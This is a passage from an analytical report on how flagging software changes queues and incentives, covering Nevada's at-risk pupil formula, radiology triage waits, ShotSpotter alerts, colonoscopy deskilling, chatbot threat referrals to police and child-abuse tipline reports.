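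Nevada's count of at-risk pupils fell from over 270,000 in 2022 to under 65,000, while funding for each rose from $303 to about $2,900, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*, reprinted from the *New York Times*. Total at-risk funding therefore rose from roughly $82 million to $198.7 million by Education Week (2024)'s count. The fall in pupil numbers also overstates the change in support, because Nevada had previously paid for much of its help through separate grants. *Finally, A Review of At-Risk*, by Educate Nevada Now, which opposes the new formula, says the formula serves about as many pupils as those grants did.

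Individual schools could still lose much of their at-risk funding. At the Mater Academy charter schools in Las Vegas, the number of students counted as at-risk fell from well over 2,000 to 70, which would have cut that funding from more than $600,000 to about $200,000. Carson City's count also fell by more than 2,000, but the higher rate per pupil more than offset the drop, and the district created a new support post at every school.

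The flags also change a lot from year to year. Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, found that 47% of the 63,047 pupils who qualified in 2022–23 no longer did a year later. Many had left Nevada's public schools, but 16,984 (27% of the original group) stopped qualifying because their scores changed. If the state had instead flagged pupils whose families were in certain welfare programmes, only 12% would have stopped qualifying because they no longer met that criterion.

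Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* argues that pupils lose their funding just as it starts to help. This would be a self-cancelling loop, and much faster than Wisconsin's, because it requires only a new score, not a retrained model. But these figures don't show that it happened. Schools had barely begun to receive money under the new rule when the state did its second count, so most of the changes in scores probably had other causes.

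The rule could also reward schools for looking worse. A school that persuades more parents to log on to its website might improve its pupils' scores and lose money as a result. The company keeps the weights secret, which makes the score harder to manipulate but also harder to check. There is no evidence so far that any school has tried to manipulate it.

The cut-off is a ranking, so the number of at-risk pupils can't show whether the money is helping. Even if every pupil in Nevada became more likely to graduate, a fifth of them would still fall below the cut-off. While 16,984 pupils lost their at-risk status because of their scores, another 19,055 gained it. The state's school funding commission was due to reconsider the formula on 15 May 2026.

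## AI-sorted medical scans and gunshot alerts

A hospital's list of unread scans is a ranking, like Nevada's list of at-risk pupils, so when software moves one scan up, others wait longer.

Radiologists usually read scans in order of arrival, apart from any that a colleague has marked urgent. Triage software checks each new scan for signs of an emergency, such as bleeding in the brain, and moves suspected cases to the front of the list. It removes no scans, so a radiologist eventually reads every one. Hospitals therefore largely avoid selective labels and find out about most of the emergencies that the software missed, though possibly hours later.

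### How much longer the other scans wait

Suppose nine scans arrive in an average hour and one radiologist can read ten. A list still builds up, because scans arrive at random and some take longer to read than others. If λ is the number arriving per hour, μ the number the radiologist can read and ρ = λ ÷ μ the load, the average wait is

W = ρ ÷ (μ − λ) = 0.9 ÷ (10 − 9) = 0.9 hours, or 54 minutes

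Now suppose the software flags a share f of the scans. The radiologist finishes the scan in hand, then reads flagged scans before any others. On average, a new scan arrives with 5.4 minutes of reading left on the scan in hand (a 90% chance that the radiologist is busy, times six minutes). The average waits are then

flagged: 5.4 ÷ (1 − 0.9f) minutes

unflagged: 5.4 ÷ [(1 − 0.9f) × (1 − 0.9)] minutes

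| Share flagged | Flagged scans wait | Unflagged scans wait | Average of all scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 minutes | 59 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 50% | 10 minutes | 98 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 90% | 28 minutes | 284 minutes | 54 minutes |

The last column never changes because of what queueing theorists call the conservation law. If ρ₁ is the load from flagged scans, W₁ their average wait, and ρ₂ and W₂ the same for unflagged scans, then

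ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ = a constant

Changing the order of the list doesn't change the amount of unread work on it, which depends on what has arrived and how fast the radiologist reads. In this form, the law assumes that scans arrive at random, that the radiologist never rests while scans are waiting and finishes each scan before starting another, and that the sorting doesn't change how long a scan takes to read. The plain average stays at 54 minutes only if flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read. If flagged scans took longer, putting them first would raise the average.

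If the software misses an emergency, the scan waits with the unflagged ones. The patient then waits an extra five minutes if the software flags 10% of scans, and an extra 44 minutes if it flags half. The same happens with emergencies the software wasn't built to find, so a tool that looks only for brain bleeds will push back a scan that shows a blood clot in the lung.

A hospital worried about missed cases might lower the threshold, but this can make the average emergency wait longer. If the software has a recall of 90% and flags 10% of scans, the average emergency waits 11 minutes. If the hospital raises recall to 95% by flagging half of all scans, the average emergency waits 14 minutes, and those the software still misses wait 98. With half of all scans flagged, recall would have to reach about 98% to bring the average back to 11 minutes. If the software flags everything, every patient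 waits 54 minutes again.

Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, which authorises triage software, have modelled this queue in more detail. In Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, the radiologist interrupts an ordinary reading as soon as a flagged scan arrives and later resumes it without losing time. In their main example, one radiologist takes ten minutes per scan and is busy 80% of the time, one scan in ten shows the disease, and the software has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 12%. On average, scans showing the disease wait about 36 minutes less than they would without the software.

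The standard formulas give the same answer and also show which scans wait longer as a result. Without the software, scans wait an average of 40 minutes. With it, flagged scans wait about two minutes and unflagged ones about 50, including the one in 20 diseased scans that the software misses. More than half of the flagged scans show no disease.

The time saved depends heavily on how busy the radiologist is. Thompson and colleagues found that it shrinks to a few minutes in a quiet clinic, where few scans are waiting, and that it is smaller with two radiologists than with one. They also estimated how much the time saved would help stroke patients, using earlier research in which about four more patients in 100 had less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment began. The estimate assumes that reading a scan sooner brings treatment forward by the same amount of time, which won't be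 true if the patient then has to wait for a surgical team.

### Measured savings

In at least one group of stroke patients, the time saved led to earlier treatment. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026), a review, reports that the stroke team heard about a case 22 minutes sooner with software that looks for blocked arteries in the brain, and doctors began the procedure to reach the clot 23 minutes sooner.

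The same review describes a hospital where software that looks for brain bleeds cut the median time to detection from 512 minutes to 19. A typical wait of eight and a half hours suggests that nobody had thought these scans were urgent. Triage software helps such patients most, because a doctor who already suspects a bleed can ask for an immediate reading without it.

Some newer results are weaker evidence about triage than they seem. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026), the software produced its result about 59 minutes before the radiologist did. A hospital might save that time if someone acted on the result at once. The software was also less accurate during night shifts.

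*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) describes a study in which eight radiologists read chest X-rays in order of arrival, then read with AI at least four weeks later. In the second session the AI both sorted the list and helped to write the reports, so the study can't separate their effects. By the conservation law, sorting alone can't shorten the average wait across a whole list of similar scans, so any drop in that average would have to come from faster reading or from practice.

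Wrong results can also slow radiologists down, which breaks one of the law's assumptions. In one study covered by *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the median reading took 74 seconds longer when the software wrongly reported a brain bleed, and 65 seconds longer when it missed one. If 5% of scans in the first example carried a false flag and each took 74 seconds longer, the average reading time would rise by less than four seconds. The average wait would rise from 54 minutes to about 61, because the radiologist had so little time to spare. The researchers who measured the delay concluded that the lost time might outweigh the benefits in busy hospitals where bleeds are rare.

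None of these results shows how long unflagged scans waited, or whether fewer patients died or were left disabled. Hospitals already have most of the data needed to check the waits, since their systems normally record when each scan arrived and when a radiologist reported on it. The most useful comparison would be between the wait for emergencies the software missed and the wait for similar emergencies before the hospital used the software.

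### Gunshot alerts and ordinary emergency calls

Triage software only changes the order in which a hospital reads its scans, but gunshot detectors give the police more work. People who call the police about something else may therefore wait longer.

ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses microphones on buildings and lampposts. Software picks out sounds that may be gunfire and locates their source. A company employee then reviews the recording before police receive an alert. Chicago introduced the system in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018.

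Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, found that after gunshot alerts began, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer to emergency calls unrelated to gunfire, officers arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%. In a 2024 draft covering all of the most urgent ("Priority 1") calls, they estimated delays of about one minute for dispatch and two for arrival. About 3% of these calls led to an arrest, so a 9% fall means roughly three fewer arrests per 1,000 calls.

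Chicago gave each alert the same priority as a Priority 1 call. Officers had to search the area within 25 metres of the reported location, which took about 20 minutes. With around 70 alerts a day and typically three or more officers at each, the searches took up about 75 hours of police time a day.

To isolate the effect, the researchers compared the change in response times in each district when alerts began with the change over the same period in districts without them. Response times in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The delays were also largest when police were short of time:

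| Conditions | Increase in time to dispatch | Increase in time to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| More officer hours than usual | 14% | 8% |
| Fewer officer hours than usual | 27% | 17% |

During the day shift, when alerts were least common, arrival times barely changed. Each extra alert in a district added about six seconds to that day's average dispatch time and eight seconds to the average arrival time. This is good evidence that the alerts caused at least part of the delay. But districts with the system averaged six alerts a day, which at those rates explains only about 36 seconds of the one-minute dispatch delay and 48 seconds of the longer arrival delay. The rest might come from busy days, when delays accumulate, or from something else that changed in those districts.

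The data centres that Chicago police opened in many of the same districts, on average within about ten weeks of the alerts starting, may also explain the delays. But the delays remained when the researchers accounted for these centres, and when they left out any single district. The delays became statistically unclear when the researchers left out every district that never got ShotSpotter. The arrival figures are less reliable than the dispatch figures because officers did not record an arrival time for about 45% of calls.

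City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) doubts that alerts could cause much delay. In 2024 Chicago police got 2,000 to 3,000 alerts a month without a matching emergency call, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 Priority 1 calls. But a small amount of extra work can cause long delays when staff are already busy. In the radiology example, 5% more scans would nearly double the average wait, from 54 minutes to 103. A police district wouldn't slow down that sharply because it has many officers, but the same principle would explain why the delays were worst when fewer officers were on duty.

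### SoundThinking's reply

SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) rejects the claim that ShotSpotter slows emergency response. It responds to Campaign Zero, a group that campaigns against police violence, and doesn't address Topper and Ferrazares. The company argues that most gunfire goes unreported, so police who install the system discover more emergencies and have more to do. Dispatchers then rightly put gunfire ahead of less serious calls, in the company's view. The company also cites research that police reach gunfire faster after an alert than after a call.

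According to this reply, other callers may wait longer, but the wait is justified. That could be right for a noise complaint, but the Chicago study found delays among Priority 1 calls, which include fights in progress and other threats to life. Even strong evidence of faster arrival at shootings doesn't show that those callers weren't delayed.

The size of that benefit in Chicago is also disputed. SoundThinking cites police data showing that officers responded about 2.4 minutes faster to gun violence reported only by ShotSpotter than to gun violence reported only by phone. South Side Weekly describes a study that used GPS data from patrol cars instead of the arrival times that officers logged. The study found that responses to ShotSpotter alerts were only about ten seconds faster for non-fatal shootings and reports of shots, and no faster for fatal shootings. An alert may still reach police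 before anyone phones, and the extra time matters when someone is bleeding.

The strongest argument for ShotSpotter is that it may save lives. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites the University of Chicago Crime Lab, which compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without the system. Victims were about four percentage points less likely to die where police had it, or about 85 fewer deaths a year. The Crime Lab estimated about a three in four chance that the system saves lives on this scale, which is suggestive but falls short of the usual scientific standard.

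Topper and Ferrazares found no clear change in the number of gun victims, which is compatible with an effect on how many victims survive. They also estimated that police took 69 seconds longer to reach medical emergencies. Ambulance crews sometimes wait for police before entering a dangerous scene, so this delay could also lead to deaths, but they didn't measure deaths among those patients.

### Switching the sensors off

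Chicago turned ShotSpotter off in September 2024. If its alerts had been delaying police responses to other calls, those responses should then have become faster. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that police reached Priority 1 calls unrelated to gunfire 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had lost their sensors.

The real effect is probably much smaller. SoundThinking points out that response times also improved by two minutes in areas that never had sensors, which leaves a difference of 2.2 minutes. The comparison also sets spring and summer against autumn and winter, when Chicago gets fewer urgent calls, and the areas with sensors already had more summer crime.

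In SoundThinking's monthly breakdown, areas with and without sensors had almost the same average response times in July and August. In October and November, the areas that had lost their sensors were about 0.6 minutes faster. That difference is in the same direction as Topper and Ferrazares's result, but four months of data can't rule out a seasonal change. The project's director, Robert Vargas, told the city council that the analysis wasn't meant to definitively establish causation and promised a causal study for August 2026, according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

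### How an unconfirmed alert becomes a correct one

SoundThinking reports that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate. The company counts an alert as correct unless a police force reports it as a mistake:

accuracy = 1 − (reported false alarms + reported misses) ÷ (alerts + reported misses)

Officers often find nothing at the scene and may not know whether someone fired a gun and left or set off a firework. A 2021 study by the MacArthur Justice Center, cited by University of Michigan (2026), found that 89% of alerts in Chicago turned up no gun crime. Suppose that out of 1,000 alerts, officers find evidence of a gun crime at 110, report 30 as false alarms and find no evidence either way at the other 860. The formula gives an accuracy of 97%. The true precision could be from 11% to 97%, depending on how many of the 860 sounds were gunshots.

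This uncertainty also affects the case for buying the system. SoundThinking often cites research that only 12% of gunfire leads to an emergency call, but that research used ShotSpotter detections to count the gunfire. If residents reported 120 of 1,000 detections and half of the detections were false, the true reporting rate could be as high as 24%.

The alerts may also change how often people call. Emergency calls in Pittsburgh have fallen by half since the city introduced ShotSpotter, according to a 2025 city report that SoundThinking cites. The University of Michigan briefing says calls fell soon after ShotSpotter was introduced because residents reported gunfire less often, not because gun crime fell. If people stop calling because they expect the sensors to detect the shots, police will learn of a larger share of gunfire only through ShotSpotter, and the system will look more necessary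 than when the city bought it. This would be a reinforcing loop, but the fall in calls doesn't prove that one exists, since gunfire itself may have declined.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

Doctors, too, may search less carefully once they are used to AI help. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could become cancer. AI can scan the video and draw a box around anything suspicious.

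In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using such software. The doctors still did some examinations without it, and the researchers compared those with examinations from before the software arrived. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| Examinations without AI | Number | At least one adenoma found |
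|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 22.4% |

An adenoma is a benign growth that can turn into cancer. The detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. But this was a before-and-after study covering only six months in one country, so a change in the patients or the season could account for some of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills in this way.

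A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 didn't find such a loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp (any such growth) at least five millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
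|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, however, the results can't rule out a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, which suggests they may never have relied on it much.

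The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so the two studies measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. They cite research showing that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is marking it, a habit that could carry over to the next examination. They also describe a three-year Japanese study in which detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced, but doctors may have improved with practice over that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

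If the Polish result is right, it also affects how hospitals should judge the software. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before the AI arrived, and afterwards find them in 28% of patients examined with it and 22% of those examined without it. Patients examined with AI are no better off than before, and the others are worse off, but a hospital that compares only the two later figures will credit the AI with a six-point gain. Randomly choosing who gets the AI wouldn't fix this, because the same doctors examine both groups. The hospital would need detection rates from before the AI arrived, or from similar doctors who have never used it.

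## Flagged chatbot conversations and child-abuse tips sent to the police

Chatbot companies have staff review flagged conversations before alerting the police, just as ShotSpotter's maker has an employee review each recording. A threat typed into a chatbot therefore passes through several queues. The company's software flags conversations, staff read them and report a few, and police choose which reports to investigate. Reports of child sexual abuse images go through one more queue, at a national clearinghouse that passes them on to police forces.

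A case dropped at one stage never reaches the next, so the recall of the whole chain is the product of the recall at each stage. If the software flags 90% of real threats, reviewers report 80% of those, and police investigate 70% of those reported, then police investigate only about half of all real threats (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504).

### How OpenAI reviews threats

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how the company handled threats in ChatGPT conversations that August. When it detected users who were planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team that could ban accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company might tell the police. It did not report self-harm cases to the police because it considered ChatGPT conversations uniquely private.

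OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the review process in more detail. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, act against the account or escalate the case. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases more deeply, using structured criteria, and notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Neither post gives the number of flags or reviewers, or how long a flagged conversation waits for review.

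This process has two thresholds, one for which conversations a reviewer reads and one for which reviewed cases go to the police. Lowering the first gives reviewers more to read, while lowering the second sends the police more reports but adds much less to the reviewers' work.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. She had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. About a dozen employees discussed the case. The Next Web (2026) reports that some recommended contacting the police, but the company's leaders decided against it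 and banned the account. She opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after police had released her name.

The first account therefore met the first threshold but not the second, so a more sensitive classifier would have made no difference. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) reports that OpenAI had concluded that the account didn't show an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The attack came eight months later, so it was arguably not imminent in June. The staff may have applied the rule correctly, and the rule may have been too narrow. OpenAI failed to detect the second account.

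The right threshold depends on how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone, which one case can't show. If there were 1,000 such accounts a year and one belonged to a future attacker, a rule that caught the attacker would also report 999 other people. No one knows whether a report in June would have prevented the attack.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa, and the justice minister said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI didn't make changes. On 26 February Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, replied in a letter that OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned in June to the police, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). OpenAI also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police, as The Canadian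 Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's rule still includes the words "imminent and credible", but a threat can now meet it with less detail. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that OpenAI promised to tell police about threats even when the user names no target or time. The April post adds that the user need not mention the means of attack either. OpenAI may have started loosening the rule before the shooting. Global News asked the company when it had made its earlier changes, after getting no answer to similar questions the day before.

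### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, about two a day. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests, or how many users and conversations they came from. OpenAI also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so the total doesn't show whether referrals rose after the rule changed.

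OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and cited two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and one about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI reported the farmer to the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. That means police arrested him around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter it was reporting on.

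The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If OpenAI did leave out the replies, the Brazilian police had less context than OpenAI's reviewers, who can read the surrounding conversation.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reports users to the police. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged her conversations, an employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and told local police. She faces a felony charge of making a written threat. Wilkins doesn't say how many users Anthropic has reported.

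Arrests are a poor measure of whether such reports are correct. In the Florida case, the alleged crime is writing the message, so a conviction would confirm that she made a threat but not that she would have carried it out. A model trained to predict arrests could get very good at finding threatening sentences without getting better at identifying attackers. A report that prevents an attack can also look like a false alarm, as with hospital alerts.

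OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. To estimate precision, outsiders would also need to know how many reports police investigated and closed because they found no real danger.

### Who pays for a mistake

The company that sends a report and the police who receive it pay for different mistakes. Suppose a company thinks a user has a probability p of attacking someone. If it stays silent and the attack happens, the miss costs the company M. If it reports a harmless user, the false alarm costs it F. The company expects to lose less by reporting when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

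p > F ÷ (F + M)

The Tumbler Ridge miss had consequences for OpenAI, including a public apology and a threat of regulation. Most of the burden of a false alarm falls on the police who investigate it and the user they question. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad for the company as a false alarm, its best policy is to report anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of attacking. If the company also had to pay the police's costs, and this made each false alarm 20 times as bad for it, the cut-off would rise to about 2%.

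Companies have some reasons for restraint, since customers who feel watched may leave. But if a company reports too many people, the police may investigate fewer real threats. In an invented example, a company's reviewers have read the conversations of 90 users who pose a real threat and thousands who don't. The police have time to investigate 200 reports.

| | Stricter rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
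| Users reported | 200 | 1,000 |
| Real threats among them | 70 | 85 |
| Real threats the company doesn't report | 20 | 5 |
| Real threats that police investigate | 70 | 17 |

The last row assumes that police can't tell which reports are serious and choose 200 at random. The looser rule cuts the company's misses from 20 to five, but police investigate 53 fewer real threats. If one of the 68 real threats they didn't investigate leads to an attack, the company can point out that it sent a report. The looser rule would be better only if police could include more than 70 of the 85 real threats in the 200 reports they investigate. They are more likely to do this if each report includes the full conversation and the reviewer's reasons.

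Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues that companies should be more open about their practices instead of reporting more users to the police. Openness would help with the incentive problem if it let the public see false alarms as well as misses.

### How much of the loop has evidence

These incentives could create a reinforcing loop. After a missed case makes the news, the company lowers its threshold, more reports come in, and staff spend less time on each. They then miss another case, and the company lowers the threshold again.

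The first link has good evidence. OpenAI loosened its rule under public pressure, and Global News quotes the company's promise to keep strengthening the criteria "based on the Tumbler Ridge tragedy and the Canadian context". Public evidence doesn't show whether the new rule increased referrals, because OpenAI has published a figure for only one quarter.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers are overloaded. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that "cannot keep up" with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. The backlog could come from the new referral rule, from growth in the number of users, or from software that flags more conversations. Two referrals a day, possibly spread over many countries, are unlikely to overwhelm the police, although an urgent threat can take up many officers for a day.

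Users may also stop confiding in chatbots, but nobody appears to have measured this. Facebook users commented less for a while after the platform deleted one of their comments, but they had received a warning. The woman in Florida told investigators that she used Claude like a "diary", apparently unaware that employees could read it. News of arrests like hers could make other people more careful. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes, from leaked documents, a separate programme in which people read ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and reports of it could have the same effect. If users became more guarded, it would be hard to tell which practice was responsible.

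If people with violent thoughts stopped typing them into ChatGPT, or moved to a chatbot that nobody monitors, OpenAI would see fewer flags even though the danger was the same. That drop could easily look like success. ChatGPT would also have fewer chances to direct people in distress to professional help.

### The child-abuse tipline

In the United States, reports of child sexual abuse images go to the CyberTipline, run by the non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). It received 21.3 million reports of such material in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). That is about 58,000 a day, compared with OpenAI's two referrals a day for threats of violence.

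Many of these reports give police nothing to act on. About 1.1 million of them, or one in 20, came from Amazon AI and were about content its model had found. NCMEC classified none of those as containing actionable information about an offender or a victim. Police and non-profits have complained that it is increasingly hard to keep up with the volume, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge. This is weak evidence of how much time investigators lose.

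Reports with a link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025, but this increase doesn't show how much more common AI-generated abuse images became. In more than 200,000 cases, NCMEC couldn't determine what part AI had played because the report lacked detail. The category also covers exploitation through chat and the use of AI tools on existing files, as well as attempts to generate abuse images. A user who uploads an old abuse photograph to a chatbot could therefore add to the total even though AI didn't make it.

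Excluding all the unclear reports would still leave roughly 200,000, more than 40 times the 2023 total. Some of that increase must come from wider use of AI, and some from companies looking harder. The research institute Childlight, which published the comparison, warns that reporting practices can make it look as if there has been a surge. It recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of real children and mixtures of the two. Real children are clearly being harmed, since NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims in cases involving AI-generated material across 2024 and 2025.

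To address weak reports, OpenAI made better reporting by companies one of the three priorities in its April 2026 policy proposals. But OpenAI says its own child safety team reports "all instances" of abuse material. That policy protects the company from accusations of hiding anything, and leaves investigators to work out which reports matter most.

Other companies report too little. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), by ROOST, a group that makes free safety tools, says that a few companies send the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers send few or none. The tipline can therefore get too few useful reports from some companies and too many poor ones from others. ROOST also points out that if more companies start looking, the number of reports may rise without any increase in abuse.

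### A classifier with half as many flags

In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier, free to approved organisations. Companies have long used hash matching, which compares an upload with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A classifier can also flag abuse images that nobody has identified before. OpenAI's also indicates whether an image may be AI-generated.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also said that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first estimate. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 with the same 100 among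 them, and precision would rise from 10% to 19%. The actual precision of both tools could be much higher or lower, because OpenAI's figures only compare one tool with the other.

The saving mainly benefits the company's reviewers. If they were already discarding false alarms before reporting, police would get as many reports as before. Police might get more, because organisations that couldn't previously afford a classifier can now use one. OpenAI approves only organisations that have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, which should keep many false alarms out of the tipline.

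Three early users of the classifier reported different measures of its results. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, which is a measure of precision. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, but that rate also depends on the company's rules. SafetyKit measured recall and found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

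OpenAI published a model card for the classifier, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it performed. ROOST notes that the card covers photographs and AI-generated images, but that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video and that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children. OpenAI also explains in the card that precision on a real platform can differ greatly from precision in a test because the base rate on a real platform is usually far lower.

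The largest published gap in detection rates is by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the classifier's main signal caught about 61% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. They credit OpenAI for disclosing the gap and say it should investigate the cause. Other developers of such classifiers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their tools do better.

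A gap like this could sustain itself. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on data from NCMEC's past cases, which include only abuse that someone found and reported. If companies rely on this classifier and train the next one on the images it flags, the same amount of abuse would yield about 30% fewer training images of Black children than of other children. The next classifier would have fewer examples of the group that this one misses most often. There is no evidence that this has happened, and investigators also get images from seized computers and reports from the public. Developers could reduce the risk by taking enough of the training images from those sources.

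## Ways to measure what flagging does over time

To find out whether OpenAI's image classifier passes its blind spots on to its successor, someone would have to record which training images came from its flags. Many questions about patrols, hospital alerts and gunshot sensors also remain open because records are missing. An organisation can collect most of these records cheaply if it starts before switching the software on.

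### What to write down

| What to log for each case | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Score, threshold and model version | Finding cases that just missed a flag, and telling a change in the software from a change in the world |
| Reason for examining the case (score, chance or a colleague's request), and its probability | Correcting for where staff looked |
| Whether a person saw the flag, and when | Separating the effect of the flag from the effect of being a high-risk case |
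| What that person did | Finding out whether anyone acts on flags |
| Outcome and its date | Checking the prediction |
| Who recorded the outcome | Spotting outcomes that the flag may have influenced |

Plainfield's crime reports lacked the last item, which matters in hospitals too. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient if its software had already rated that patient as likely to return. The readmission then counts as a correct prediction.

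### Why precision alone misleads

Most organisations can easily calculate precision, because the outcomes of flagged cases are already in their files. But precision can rise while the software gets worse. Suppose a hospital flags 100 patients a year as likely to return, and a follow-up appointment halves a patient's risk:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients who would return without an appointment | 40 | 30 |
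| Patients who get an appointment | 100 | 0 |
| Patients who return | 20 | 30 |
| Recorded precision | 20% | 30% |

In the second year, the software picked out fewer of the right patients, the follow-up clinic closed, and more people came back to hospital. Anyone who looked only at the last row would think the software had improved. The hospital needs to know what would have happened to flagged patients without help, and what happened to the patients the software never flagged.

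### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses random audits to learn about tax returns it would not otherwise examine. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the agency's National Research Program, which audits about 15,000 returns a year. The IRS groups taxpayers by income and the credits they claim, then selects returns at random from each group. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, whereas an ordinary audit covers only a few issues.

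The IRS uses the results to estimate the "tax gap" between what people owe and what they pay, and to train a scoring model that helps choose returns for ordinary audits. It doesn't train the model on those audits, so scrutinizing one kind of return more closely can't raise that kind's future scores. This avoids the feedback loop that arises when police forecasts are trained on what patrols discover.

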